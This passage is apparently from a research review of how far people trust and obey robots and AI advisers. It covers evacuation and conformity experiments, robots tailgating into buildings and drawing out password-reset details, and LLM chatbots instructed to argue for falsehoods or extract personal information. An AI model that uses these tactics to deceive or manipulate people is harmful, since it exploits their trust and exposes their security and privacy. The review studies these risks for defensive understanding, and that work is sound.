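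That weakens the idea that people in the real corridor saw no connection between the bad tour and the robot's directions in a fire, because people online should have missed the connection too. But the real corridor also had smoke, noise and a physical robot, and only the online robot asked people whether they wanted its help. A direct question gives people a moment to remember what the robot did earlier.

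Sceptics can fairly say that people learn from a robot's mistakes when they stop to think. But emergencies rarely leave time for that, so the result of the physical experiment is still the better guide to what people would do in one.

### Adults who resisted robots

In calmer settings, adults can resist pressure from robots. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people say which of three lines matches a fourth after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. In Asch's original, participants went along with the group on 32% of such trials.

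Vollmer's team assigned 60 adults to do the task alone, with three people who were in on the experiment, or with three small humanoid robots. The people or robots gave false answers on 12 of 18 trials. Adults made significantly more mistakes with the human group, and 83% of those mistakes matched the group's answer. With the robots, they did about as well as people working alone. In an earlier experiment, four robots of the same model also failed to sway adults.

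Children aged seven to nine did conform. On the trials where the robots gave false answers, the 22 children who sat with them were less accurate than the 21 who worked alone, and 74% of the first group's mistakes matched the robots' answers. That group did no worse on the other trials, so the robots weren't just distracting them. The children may have been responding to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues reply that robots usually belong to someone and may carry that person's influence. The study also had no group of children with human peers, so it doesn't show whether robots sway children more or less than other children do.

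In *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015) got adults to change their minds somewhat more often. They asked 56 people which of two bottles was heavier, which of two sounds was higher and which colour dominated a picture. A child-sized humanoid robot called iCub then gave its own answer, and people could keep theirs or switch. A hidden operator made the robot disagree unless the right answer was obvious.

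On average, people switched to the robot's answer in 31.5% of these disagreements, but in only 19.9% when the question called for social judgment, such as whether a swimming cap or flip-flops matter more at a pool. Several participants said they trusted iCub's perception more than their own. One, a musician, said she trusted her own ears on the sounds.

The robot contradicted every answer people gave, so switching to its answer wasn't always a mistake. Still, these adults switched less than a third of the time, even on close judgments where a machine might have better sensors. That rate is far below the evacuation study's, where all 26 participants followed the robot.

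Neither experiment resembles a fire, though. The adults looking at lines could see the answer, and those lifting bottles had at least felt the weights. A visitor in a smoky building has very little information of her own. The selective deference in these studies suggests that people defer when they can't check the answer, which is when a robot could most easily mislead them.

### Assistants that were always wrong

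*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this question when people couldn't check the assistants' advice. The conversations were on-screen text, with no robot, but the researchers had instructed the assistants to argue for assigned answers, including false ones, which is close to what a compromised robot might do.

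Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth on the same scale would be smoother. They also rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The instructions warned that the advisor might be wrong.

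The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer in that fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Confidence on the fifth question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | High | 67% | not tested | 21% |
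| 3 | No | High | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation partly adjusted to the assistant's record. In the first experiment, 61% still gave in to an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row, while about 40% would have switched by chance. People who never learned the right answer didn't adjust at all. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is within chance, so an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people about as often as one that had always been right.

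The third experiment is the harsher test because participants began the fifth question 95% confident in the correct answer, and the assistant always argued for the wrong one. When the assistant had also been wrong on the earlier questions and participants had received no feedback, it persuaded nearly half of them to abandon the correct answer.

Participants showed some ability to tell true claims from false ones. In the early conversations of that experiment, without feedback, assistants won 81% of disagreements when arguing for the truth and 48% when arguing for a falsehood. Participants often resisted a false claim, but they didn't become suspicious of the assistant that made it.

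In the third experiment, some people got only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer and no argument. The hint persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the assistant. Most of the assistant's influence therefore came from what it said in the conversation, rather than from people deferring to an AI's answer. A robot pointing down a corridor gives something more like a hint, so its success at Georgia Tech needs another explanation, such as the smoke.

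The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, the AI won 83% of disagreements and the humans won 50%. By the fifth, the AI did much better with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but the record made no clear difference for the humans. This could mean that people trust AI more readily, or it could mean that the AI argued better, since its messages were about four times as long and the human advisers often didn't know much about the question.

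In the first experiment, people whose assistant had always been wrong rated two explanations almost equally, giving honest error 5.7 out of 7 and instructions to mislead 5.9. They knew something was wrong but couldn't tell whether the assistant was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them. This matters for hijacked and misaligned robots, because someone who mistakes a hijacked robot for an error-prone one may keep using it, only a little more carefully.

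The rows of the table without feedback are probably the closest match to a fire, because nobody learns whether a robot's evacuation directions are right until they reach the door. The volunteers who got the roundabout tour had some feedback, since they saw the robot make a mistake, but only about finding a meeting room. The match is still loose, because Jones and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers, mostly tested undergraduates, and gave each participant only one session with the assistant.

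### Comparisons that would settle it

The experiment at Georgia Tech never compared the robot with anything else that could have pointed people the same way. The most useful comparison would be with a human guide, such as a steward in a high-visibility vest, who gets lost leading people to the meeting room and later points them towards the dark room. If people abandoned the steward but kept following a robot that had made the same mistake, that would be strong evidence that they overtrust robots. If they followed both, the result would reflect how people behave in emergencies rather than a particular trust in robots.

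A plain lit arrow pointing at the dark room would test whether the robot matters. Some participants should get no guidance, to show which exit people choose by themselves. Researchers have tried parts of this design in simulation. Robinette and Howard, in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, had 15 volunteers each go through seven simulated evacuations, one without a robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had a robot give directions that conflicted with the movement of an animated crowd, and found that people followed the robot more when it explained itself. Neither study compared a person and a robot giving the same wrong directions in a real building.

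Two cheaper changes would address other objections. Researchers could invite people to a reading test without mentioning the robot, so that it seemed to belong to the building. The robot could also ask half the participants in the corridor whether they wanted its help. If that question alone made them as cautious as people were online, the conflict between the two sets of results would mostly disappear.

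Testing all of this would take more participants. If one kind of guide sent two thirds of people into the dark room and another sent one third, an experiment would need about 35 people with each guide to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

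## The case that trust in robots is a security weakness

Some researchers treat people's readiness to go along with robots as a security weakness because an attacker can exploit it whatever people's motives are. If a student holds a door open for a robot, it gets inside whether the student acted out of trust, politeness or curiosity. Whoever controls a robot could use it to enter buildings, collect personal details or get people to do things for them.

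*Robot Social Engineering* (Postnikoff, 2020) defines the term as social engineering performed by a social robot, whether the robot acts by itself or someone steers it. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist at Ghent University, warned that people tend not to consider the risks because they assume a robot is "benevolent and trustworthy". His warning appeared in *Social exposure* (2019), a statement from Kaspersky, a security company that worked with his group.

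The experiments behind this view are evidence about compliance. Researchers played the attacker, and nobody broke into a robot.

Postnikoff argues that someone who hijacks a household robot has an advantage over an ordinary con artist. A con artist has to invent an identity and get people to accept it, but the hijacker immediately takes over the robot's identity, relationships and place in the home. For example, a family may have named their vacuum robot and stopped noticing where it goes. A hijacker could steer it from room to room, listen to conversations and learn when the house is empty. The hijacker would have to keep the robot's behaviour roughly normal, because the family would wonder why it was entering rooms it had always avoided. People may also not realise what a robot can record. In one study that Postnikoff describes, most people who had watched a video of a robot were surprised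 to learn that it had a 360-degree camera.

### A robot at the dormitory door

In March 2016, Booth and colleagues tested whether people would let a robot into two Harvard dormitories that residents open with a swipe card. In the evenings, a knee-high wheeled robot waited by the door while a hidden operator watched through its camera. When people approached, it said "Hello! Would you let me in?", and if they kept walking it added "Please?" The robot couldn't slip in behind anyone, so someone had to hold the door or press the wheelchair button. Signs at the entrances discouraged residents from letting others follow them in, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

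The experiment involved 108 people in 72 encounters. For comparison, the robot sometimes waited inside and asked people to let it out. In other encounters it posed as a food-delivery robot.

| Request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave, no disguise | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, posing as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

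Booth and colleagues had expected people to be warier of letting the robot in than of letting it out. The difference between 19% and 40% was not statistically significant, so they concluded that individuals were as likely to help in either direction. A sample of 26 people is too small to support that conclusion. If those were the true rates, they would have needed about 70 people in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

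*In automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, reports that only one of the 108 participants asked the robot if it had card access. The robot repeated its request, and that person's group let it in anyway. Some people were more cautious; one backed away and used a door 20 metres off, and another ran to fetch the security guard.

In 15 of the 72 encounters, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, either at the time or in an interview afterwards. They still helped it in 13 of those 15 cases (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups), compared with 29 of the other 57. Booth and colleagues report that participants didn't appear to be joking. They suggest that responsibility was diffused because everyone in a building with guards and staff could assume that someone else would deal with the problem.

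These results don't establish that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the interviews may have inflated it. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they did so. People asked about their concerns may list dangers they only thought of afterwards. Still, if some people did suspect a bomb before they opened the door, teaching them to recognise suspicious robots wouldn't have kept the robot out.

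### What a role and a group change

The delivery disguise took little effort. Booth and colleagues made a website for a fictional start-up called Robot Grub, gave the robot a clear box of cookies from a shop that students knew, and added one line to its script, "I am making a delivery." With the disguise, the share of individuals who let the robot in rose from 19% to 76%.

Many people who met the undisguised robot called the situation weird and said they couldn't work out its purpose. When it carried cookies, almost everyone thought it was delivering them, and nobody gave not knowing its purpose as a reason for helping or refusing. People therefore seem not to ask whether a robot has permission to enter once its role explains why it is there, even though the cookies gave this robot no more right to enter. But the disguise changed the robot's appearance, words and cargo at once, so the experiment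 can't show which mattered. The cookies may simply have made people like it.

Groups let the robot in at similar rates with and without the disguise. A group is more likely than one person to let it in partly because only one member has to hold the door. If each person has a 19% chance of helping, a pair acting independently would let the robot in about 34% of the time. Most of the groups were pairs, yet undisguised robots got past 71% of groups, so being in a group probably also changed how people behaved. This comparison is rough because the 19% comes from only 16 people.

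Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by each other and suppressed their doubts. Postnikoff thinks it may have been hard for any one person to refuse. Groups also tended to laugh and talk about how cool the robot was, so some may have let it in for fun. One participant admitted she had helped the delivery version only to get a Snapchat video.

As robots become more common, their novelty will wear off, but people will also find a delivery robot more believable. Booth and colleagues think people's overtrust may be fragile, and that a warning about a real break-in by a robot would make them more careful. That seems likely, at least for a while. But the students had just received a warning about human intruders, and people still let the robot in 37 of the 61 times it asked to enter.

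### Three tests of a supposedly hacked robot

In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer, Belpaeme and colleagues (2020) set out to model what an attacker could do with a hijacked robot. A hidden operator drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, with a game controller and spoke through it in an altered voice.

In the first study, Pepper stood by a secure door in a building in central Ghent that houses a public library, a technology incubator and a microelectronics research institute. Staff needed badges to get through the door and had strict instructions not to let anyone else in. Pepper asked passers-by to hold it open. Of 20 people, eight let the robot in, eight ignored it, and four challenged it and refused. The researchers then gave the robot a pizza box and sent it back around lunchtime. Staff let it in every time, in about a dozen encounters.

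The pizza box occupied the robot's hands, which gave people an obvious reason to open the door and explained the visit. The effect was close to that of the cookies at Harvard, and these people were employees with explicit orders. A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Pepper first visited without the box, so some staff may have already seen it and decided it was harmless.

The second study tested whether Pepper could extract personal information. Five people came to evaluate its conversation skills in Dutch, and a researcher left each of them alone with it on a pretext. The robot obtained about one personal detail per minute. In one conversation, it said that it would love to cycle but had no legs, and asked whether the participant had a car. Within a few lines, the participant had told it what their first car was and when and where they were born, all of which can help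 someone reset a password. Kaspersky reports that the method worked on four of the five participants, though this is a very small sample.

The third study had four participants, recruited in a public library. They believed the robot would help train office cleaners. The robot gave them a list of chores that included plugging a stray USB stick into a computer and opening a sealed envelope to show the robot its contents. All four plugged in the stick, which could have carried malware, and three opened the envelope.

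Wolfert and colleagues caution that this last sample was small and that the robot may have stood in for the experimenter's authority. The concern about authority also applies to the conversation study, because participants in both studies had good reason to think they were there to talk to the robot or do its chores. The door study is better evidence because the staff were passing by on their way to work.

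The home experiment at Hertfordshire provides evidence of unsafe computer use from a larger sample. According to Postnikoff, all 40 guests logged in to the friend's laptop, and the robot could have sent them to a website containing malware instead of to recipes.

None of the people in Ghent had a history with Pepper. The studies therefore apply at least as well to an attacker who brings a robot to the door as to one who hijacks a robot people already know. To test how much a hijacker gains from existing trust, researchers would have to let the robot earn some trust before anyone misuses it.

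### Trust earned first and used afterwards

*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment based on Kevin Mitnick's model of social engineering. In that model, an attacker researches a target, develops trust and rapport, exploits the trust to get the target to do something, and then uses what they gained. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the full procedure.

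Sixty-one Italian adults came one at a time to a room furnished like a playroom. An experimenter told each one they would win €7.50 for finding five hidden eggs within 20 minutes, then left them alone with iCub, the childlike humanoid that Gaudiello's team had used to test conformity.

Before the hunt began, the robot made three to five minutes of unexpected small talk. It joked a little and asked about the person's full name, job, boss, date and place of birth, siblings, partner, pet and Facebook username. The researchers took most of these questions from work on password-reset questions and identity theft. A hidden experimenter controlled when the robot spoke, and its script left no room for participants to ask questions back. Ninety-two percent of participants answered every question, and three skipped a few.

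The robot ran by itself during the hunt. When someone touched its chest, it gave a clue, first pointing to the hiding place and then offering up to three spoken hints, each more helpful than the last. The clues were always correct. People asked for an average of 17 clues and relied on them more as the game went on. When they found nothing where the robot had pointed, many searched elsewhere by themselves for the first egg, but by the fifth, everyone went back to the robot for another hint. However, the eggs also became harder to find as time ran out, so growing trust may not fully explain the change.

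Thirty-seven people found all five eggs. The robot then told them about a sixth, which the experimenter had never mentioned. It said they could keep their €7.50 or spend three more minutes looking for the egg, and either double their money or lose it all. The robot added, "I think you should give it a try!"

All 37 gambled, including people who had scored high on a test of risk aversion. Many touched the robot to accept before it had finished speaking. Afterwards, 62% said that it had influenced their decision and 24% said that it hadn't. Only 16 found the last egg, so the gamble returned an average of about €6.50, a euro less than they already had. (The researchers actually paid everyone €15.)

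The people who lost felt warmest towards the robot afterwards. Their ratings of its likeability and ability rose significantly, as did several measures of rapport, while the winners' did not. Aroyo suggests that they saw it as a child who had wanted to play and might feel bad about the loss. If victims of a real attack reacted like this, they might never report it. But the robot stated the terms honestly and the last egg existed, so the losers had not been cheated, as victims of a real attack would be.

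The experiment shows that a robot can carry out the whole sequence, but not that earning trust made the last step work. To show that, some participants would have had to receive the same offer from a robot that had given them no clues, or from a message on a screen. Everyone who received the offer accepted it, but they may have done so because they were enjoying the game. Several said they were happy to keep playing, and Aroyo acknowledges that €7.50 may have been too little to feel like a real risk. The robot also asked its personal questions before it had given any clues, so its record in the game can't explain why people answered them.

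Some participants' explanations are more worrying for security than the gambling. Five said they felt freer to answer the robot because a machine has no hidden motives and doesn't judge. One participant said the robot "behaves ethically, because someone ethical programmed it". Some participants at Georgia Tech and Hertfordshire had said much the same. Such confidence is often reasonable, but it is misplaced once someone has hijacked the robot.

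A second experiment in Aroyo's thesis used authority instead of friendliness. Sixteen people in Japan took a lesson from an android built to look exactly like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a famous professor. A hidden experimenter chose its lines. The android began with harmless requests, such as pouring water into a glass. Later it asked people to go behind a curtain that the instructions had put off limits, unlock a computer, run a program that appeared to delete records of the session, and shred papers marked as confidential.

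Participants rated half of the 14 requests as socially inappropriate. Aroyo gave them full marks for obeying immediately and fewer if the robot had to repeat itself. They scored an average of 90% on the appropriate requests and 75% on the inappropriate ones, and 56% kept what had happened secret even when the experimenter interviewed them. Their ratings of the robot's integrity fell. A few said that the robot had let them do it, so they could blame it if something went wrong. Their obedience therefore had less to do with believing the robot than with feeling that they were not responsible, much as Booth and colleagues suspected of the people who opened the door to a possible bomb.

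### Bigger samples and robots that talk for themselves

Larger studies have since tested whether people disclose information to robots, though not whether they open doors. In *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues describe a robot that 113 adults used at a public science festival in Barcelona. It recommended restaurants and offered to take a selfie with them. It also asked about food allergies, special diets and whether anyone in their party had a disability, and people answered on its touch screen. Half of them saw a privacy warning before each sensitive question, but the warnings made no significant difference to how much they disclosed overall. In an earlier study by the same group, only 6.2% of people intended to share personal information with the robot, but 98% did.

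These results suggest that the high rate of disclosure in the treasure hunt wasn't peculiar to one laboratory. But a robot that recommends restaurants has a good reason to ask about allergies, and telling it is usually sensible. The 98% is therefore weaker evidence of a security problem than it looks, since an attacker would want people to reveal things the robot had no need to know.

Evidence from robots with hidden human operators still applies to hijacked robots, since a hijacker might also steer the robot by hand. A misaligned robot, however, would have to do the persuading itself. Zhan and Such (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether software can do this. In a randomised trial with 502 people, they instructed chatbots based on large language models to draw out personal information using various strategies. The malicious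 chatbots extracted significantly more than ordinary ones. The most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy and kept people's sense of risk low. This trial is much stronger evidence than five conversations with Pepper, although the chatbots had no bodies.

Robots can apply similar social pressure. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, describes one robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script suited to their cultural background, and another that drew out intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. The pressure can also be unintentional. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk by a robot that ran on a language model, some participants felt an "obligation" to respond. None of these studies told a robot running on a language model to get something out of people that they shouldn't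 give. Anyone who did so would no longer need an operator for every robot, and could have many such conversations at once.

### What a person would have got

As with the office fire, the biggest gap in the case is that the experiments didn't compare the robot with a human. The Harvard experiment didn't test whether people would let in a student without a card who asked "Would you let me in?", or a courier with a box of cookies. The Ghent experiment didn't include a stranger at the door with a pizza, and the treasure hunt didn't include a friendly human assistant who proposed the gamble.

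The little evidence available suggests that humans may be better than robots at getting into secured places. Booth and colleagues found no research on how often people get into dormitories this way, but they cite a US government report on undercover agents who tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas. The agents succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts, or 95%, compared with 19% for the undisguised robot with individual students and 76% for the one with cookies. The airport tests date from 1999, when security was looser, and the agents presumably knew how to blend in, but the comparison still gives little reason to think that robots are especially good at gaining entry.

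The same goes for personal information. Participants in the treasure hunt said they would have given a person much the same answers, averaging 6.6 on a scale where 7 meant exactly the same. People are poor judges of what they would do, but they tell strangers a lot. Aryania and colleagues cite a survey by Junger and colleagues that involved no robot, in which 43.3% of people revealed banking details despite warnings.

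Researchers could compare how people respond to a person and a robot at a locked door, with both using the same words and carrying the same boxes. Postnikoff describes a similar comparison by Cormier and colleagues, in which either a small robot or a 27-year-old man pressed people to keep doing the tedious job of renaming computer files.

Robots could be a security weakness even if a human intruder would get in more often, because an attacker who sends a person has to find someone willing to travel to the building and risk being caught. Aroyo stresses that a robot would give social engineers the distance and anonymity of the internet along with the persuasive tools of a face-to-face meeting. An attacker in another country might accept a success rate of one in five if failed attempts had no consequences. But if people hold doors for anyone carrying a pizza, most of the weakness lies in the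 door policy, and under a rule aimed at robots, the easier method of sending a person would still work.

A fairer test of hijacking would use robots and people that the participants already know instead of strangers. Staff who would challenge an unknown courier may let in one who has brought their lunch every day for a year, and they might do the same for a robot. In these experiments, participants had known the robot for at most about half an hour before it tried to exploit their trust.

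## Whether a physical body makes people defer more

The students who opened a dormitory door and the volunteers who walked into the smoke were all responding to a robot in front of them. Those experiments can't show how much the robot's body contributed, because nobody gave the same instructions through a loudspeaker or a phone. If people defer just as much to text or a voice, the danger applies to AI advice in general, and safeguards against a bad chatbot should mostly work against a bad robot. If a body increases deference, robots need their own tests and safeguards, and results from chatbots will underestimate the risk from robots.

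Nearly all the evidence concerns overtrust and compliance when the machine has not been compromised. Much of it also records how people felt about a robot rather than what they did for it.

### Deference without a body

People follow bad advice even from assistants without a body. The consistently wrong text assistants that Jones and colleagues tested changed many people's minds, and a chatbot that someone has tampered with can do the same. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people doing cybersecurity tasks with a chatbot's help completed 16 of 30 tasks using incorrect advice. Some suspected that the last couple of answers were wrong, but they still called the chatbot helpful and didn't realise that it was compromised.

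Text also influences people on questions where a machine has no obvious expertise. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) cites several experiments in which moral advice from artificial advisers swayed people about as much as human advice did.

However, people can think highly of an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were about the same in all three groups. A study that finds only that people rate a robot as more trustworthy than a screen therefore hasn't shown that they would obey the robot more.

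### In the room or on video

The best-known evidence that a body matters is an experiment that Bainbridge and colleagues published in 2011. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a live video feed, directed participants to move books around. Participants readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. The robot then made the odd request that they put books in the trash. Bainbridge's team reported that people were more likely to do this when the robot was in the room. Wagner and colleagues describe the result more strongly, writing that people were willing to do it for the robot in the room but not for the robot on video.

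Bainbridge's team gave some participants a second video feed from above, because a flat screen makes it harder to see where a robot is pointing. *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021) reports that people still complied less than when the robot was in the room, so the missing depth probably doesn't explain the result. It is harder to rule out that people reasonably doubted whether a robot in another room knew which books it was telling them to discard. If so, they may have complied less because they doubted the robot's information, and not because it wasn't physically present.

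Reviews disagree about whether physical presence makes robots more persuasive. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in person than on a screen, whether the screen showed the same robot or a virtual character. But the survey assessed the direction of each result and did not pool effect sizes. Mara and colleagues counted only four studies in it that compared a humanoid robot in person with a video recording of one. They call the evidence from such comparisons inconclusive and mention two experiments in which the robot on video did better than the physical one.

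Mara's team then ran their own comparison at a museum in Austria. They had 120 people watch a child-sized robot discuss appointments and shopping with an actor, live, through a virtual reality headset, on a 3D screen, or on an ordinary screen. The viewing method made no difference to how likeable or eerie people found the robot, or to whether they wanted to buy one. But the robot never asked the audience to do anything, so the study provides little evidence about deference.

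In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues gathered 34 studies that compared robots in the room with video, on-screen or virtual reality versions of the same robots. They found no significant difference in how human-like the robots seemed, how strongly people felt they were with another social being, or how engaged people were. They did not analyse trust or compliance. Their estimates were also imprecise. For example, the correlation between engagement and the type of robot could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.41 to 0.04, so a moderate effect is possible.

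Esterwood and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which physical robots had stronger effects on objective measures but not on questionnaire answers. That would fit the book experiment if people do more for a robot in the room without feeling that they trust it more. Questionnaire studies would then tend to miss the effect. The newer analysis found no such pattern for engagement, but it included only five studies with objective measures.

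### A coach who won't let people stop

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) comes closer to a test of obedience. Participants practised the dull, difficult task of finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach called Alex. They could move on to a final test whenever they felt ready, but the first four times they tried, the coach urged them to keep practising. Its prompts, adapted from Milgram's obedience experiments, grew more insistent each time. The practice scores were fake and always slightly above the pass mark, so participants had good reason to think they had done enough.

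The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner with a camera on top. Half of the 60 participants had the coach beside them, and the other half saw the coach on live video from the next room. The researchers measured how long people kept practising after they first asked to stop.

| Coach | Average extra practice |
|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes |
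| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes |
| Any coach, in the room | 15.6 minutes |
| Any coach, on video | 11.7 minutes |

People practised for about four minutes longer when the coach was in the room. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but just reached it (p = 0.047) when the researchers allowed for how long each person had practised before asking to stop. The true difference could plausibly be anything from nothing to about eight minutes. The coach's presence did not significantly change the number of images people examined.

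The averages for presence include the human coach, and only ten people had each coach in each setting, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of presence for robots alone. The researchers also excluded seven people who ran out of time in the one-hour session. Some may have run out of time because they kept obeying the coach, in which case the study left out its most compliant participants.

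Together with the book experiment, this suggests that being in the room adds to a robot's influence, but probably much less than being human would.

### A human-like appearance

People obeyed the Nao, which has a head, arms and legs, for almost exactly as long as they obeyed the Roomba, a disc on wheels. Both robots used the same synthetic voice and script. The researchers wondered whether both were too small and cute to command respect, so they repeated the experiment with 91 US Air Force cadets and added Baxter, a large humanoid robot. Looking human again had only a weak effect.

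In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015) also varied the body of a robot that directed people through a tedious task. About half of the participants kept going after saying they wanted to stop. The team found no effect of the type of body, or of whether people thought the robot was acting on its own, and suggested that the robot's apparent authority might matter more. This agrees with the result at locked doors, where people let a robot in more often when it appeared to be making a delivery than when it had no disguise.

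Facial features can still affect how much people trust a robot. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) sat 32 people in front of a robot head that projects its face onto a mask, and showed each person eight faces. For each face, participants chose how many tokens to entrust to the robot, knowing that the tokens would multiply but that the robot might not return any. They entrusted significantly more tokens to faces with round eyes than to faces with narrow eyes. Eye size made no clear difference, and some participants found the large eyes "alien in appearance".

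Because the robot was present throughout, this experiment separates the effect of its appearance from the effect of its physical presence. But people who see eight faces in a row and rate each one can easily guess that the researchers are interested in faces. The only money at stake was a chance of winning a £25 voucher. The result shows that a designer, or an attacker who controls the projector, could make a robot seem somewhat more trustworthy, but not that people would follow a robot with round eyes into a dark room.

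### Movement and attention

A robot can also move around and seem to take an interest in people. Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues tested the effect of movement by giving one artificial agent several bodies that could express themselves in similar ways, but only one of the bodies could move around. Eight people used them over a month and a half. They felt closer to the moving body and liked it more, but the sample was tiny, and people can like a robot without deferring to it.

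Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, measured deference more directly by testing whether a robot that pays attention to people can get them to accept wrong answers even after it has performed badly. Eighty students each took turns with a robotic dog searching an outdoor area for cubes that would help them crack a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

The researchers independently varied the dog's competence and attentiveness. A competent dog found useful cubes, while an incompetent one found only one useful cube and otherwise failed or led the student to useless ones. An attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube and hung its head when the cube was useless. An inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react.

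The student and the dog then did nine reasoning puzzles. In each one, the student had to pick which of four shapes on a large board completed a pattern. The dog went first and stood next to its choice. It got the three easiest puzzles right and five of the harder ones wrong. The researchers had warned everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, and they gave no feedback. They counted how often each student chose the same wrong answer as the dog.

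After the search, students followed a competent dog's wrong answers about equally often whether or not it had been attentive. They followed an incompetent dog's wrong answers more often if it had been attentive, about as often as a competent dog's. Attentiveness therefore seems to have made up for a poor record. In interviews, 68% of the students with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those whose dog was incompetent and inattentive. One student said that "it made me feel that I could count on it".

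The puzzle results are weaker evidence than what students said. The key comparison, between attentive and inattentive dogs that had both searched badly, was at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). With only 20 students in each group, another experiment could easily find a much smaller effect. Still, the result may explain why people keep following robots that have failed them. It also suggests that an attacker could cover up a hijacked robot's mistakes by having it act concerned.

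Every student worked with a physical dog, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot that congratulated and consoled them would have had the same effect. The dog showed its attention physically by trotting along behind them, but the effect may have come from the students' sense that something was taking an interest in them.

### Leading the way

In an evacuation, the most important thing a body gives a robot is the ability to lead. A robot can set off down the corridor and leave someone to decide whether to stay behind, while a phone can only tell them to turn left. The evacuation experiments never isolated the effect of leading on how much people defer.

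An assistant can lead people without a physical body. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) interviewed 17 people who already had close relationships with AI companions, five of them romantic. Participants imagined seeing their companions through mixed-reality glasses, which place virtual figures in the wearer's real surroundings. They kept a photo diary for three weeks, and the researchers used AI to turn the entries into pictures of how the companion might appear in those surroundings.

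One risk raised in the study was "misguided spatial action", in which a companion directs its user wrongly in the physical world. Chen and colleagues connect this to the "spatial authority" a companion could gain by seeming to share the user's space. The study recorded people's expectations and did not test whether they would follow a companion's directions.

### Language models with and without a body

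Many of the older comparisons used robots with fixed scripts. A robot that runs on a language model can argue, and much of its influence might come from what it says, so a body might add less. Researchers could test this by putting the same model in a robot and on a screen, but recent work has mostly not done so. *Botson* (2026) describes a cheap robot built for studying how a body affects trust in a language model, with gestures that match the mood of its words. The paper gives researchers a way to run the comparison but does not report a result from it.

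*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a partial test of this question, in which people talked to language models either by voice alone or through a virtual human. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for the voice and 7.05 for the virtual human, and people also rated the voice as more effective, at 8.15 against 7.2. The differences are small compared with how much the ratings varied, and the virtual human was on a screen rather than physically present, but the results give no sign that adding a visible body increases trust.

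*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, argues that the same behaviour can be more persuasive and carry more authority when it comes from a physical robot. This is plausible, but some of the evidence the review cites is about other effects. In one study, children felt more empathy for a robot than for its on-screen version. In another, people came to trust a robot more over repeated sessions, which might also happen with a chatbot.

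Putting a language model in a robot can also make it worse to talk to. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), some participants found the robot exhausting because it responded slowly and they couldn't interrupt it. If a slow robot persuaded fewer people than a fast chatbot, the delay might explain the difference and hide the effect of the body.

### One adviser in six forms

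*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* has much of the design that a decisive experiment would need. Its 100 participants solved puzzles with no advice, with random advice from a robot, or with personalised advice from a robot's voice, a video of the robot or the robot itself. People learned more when the robot was physically present. But they had no reason to resist a helpful tutor, so the study measured how well people use good advice.

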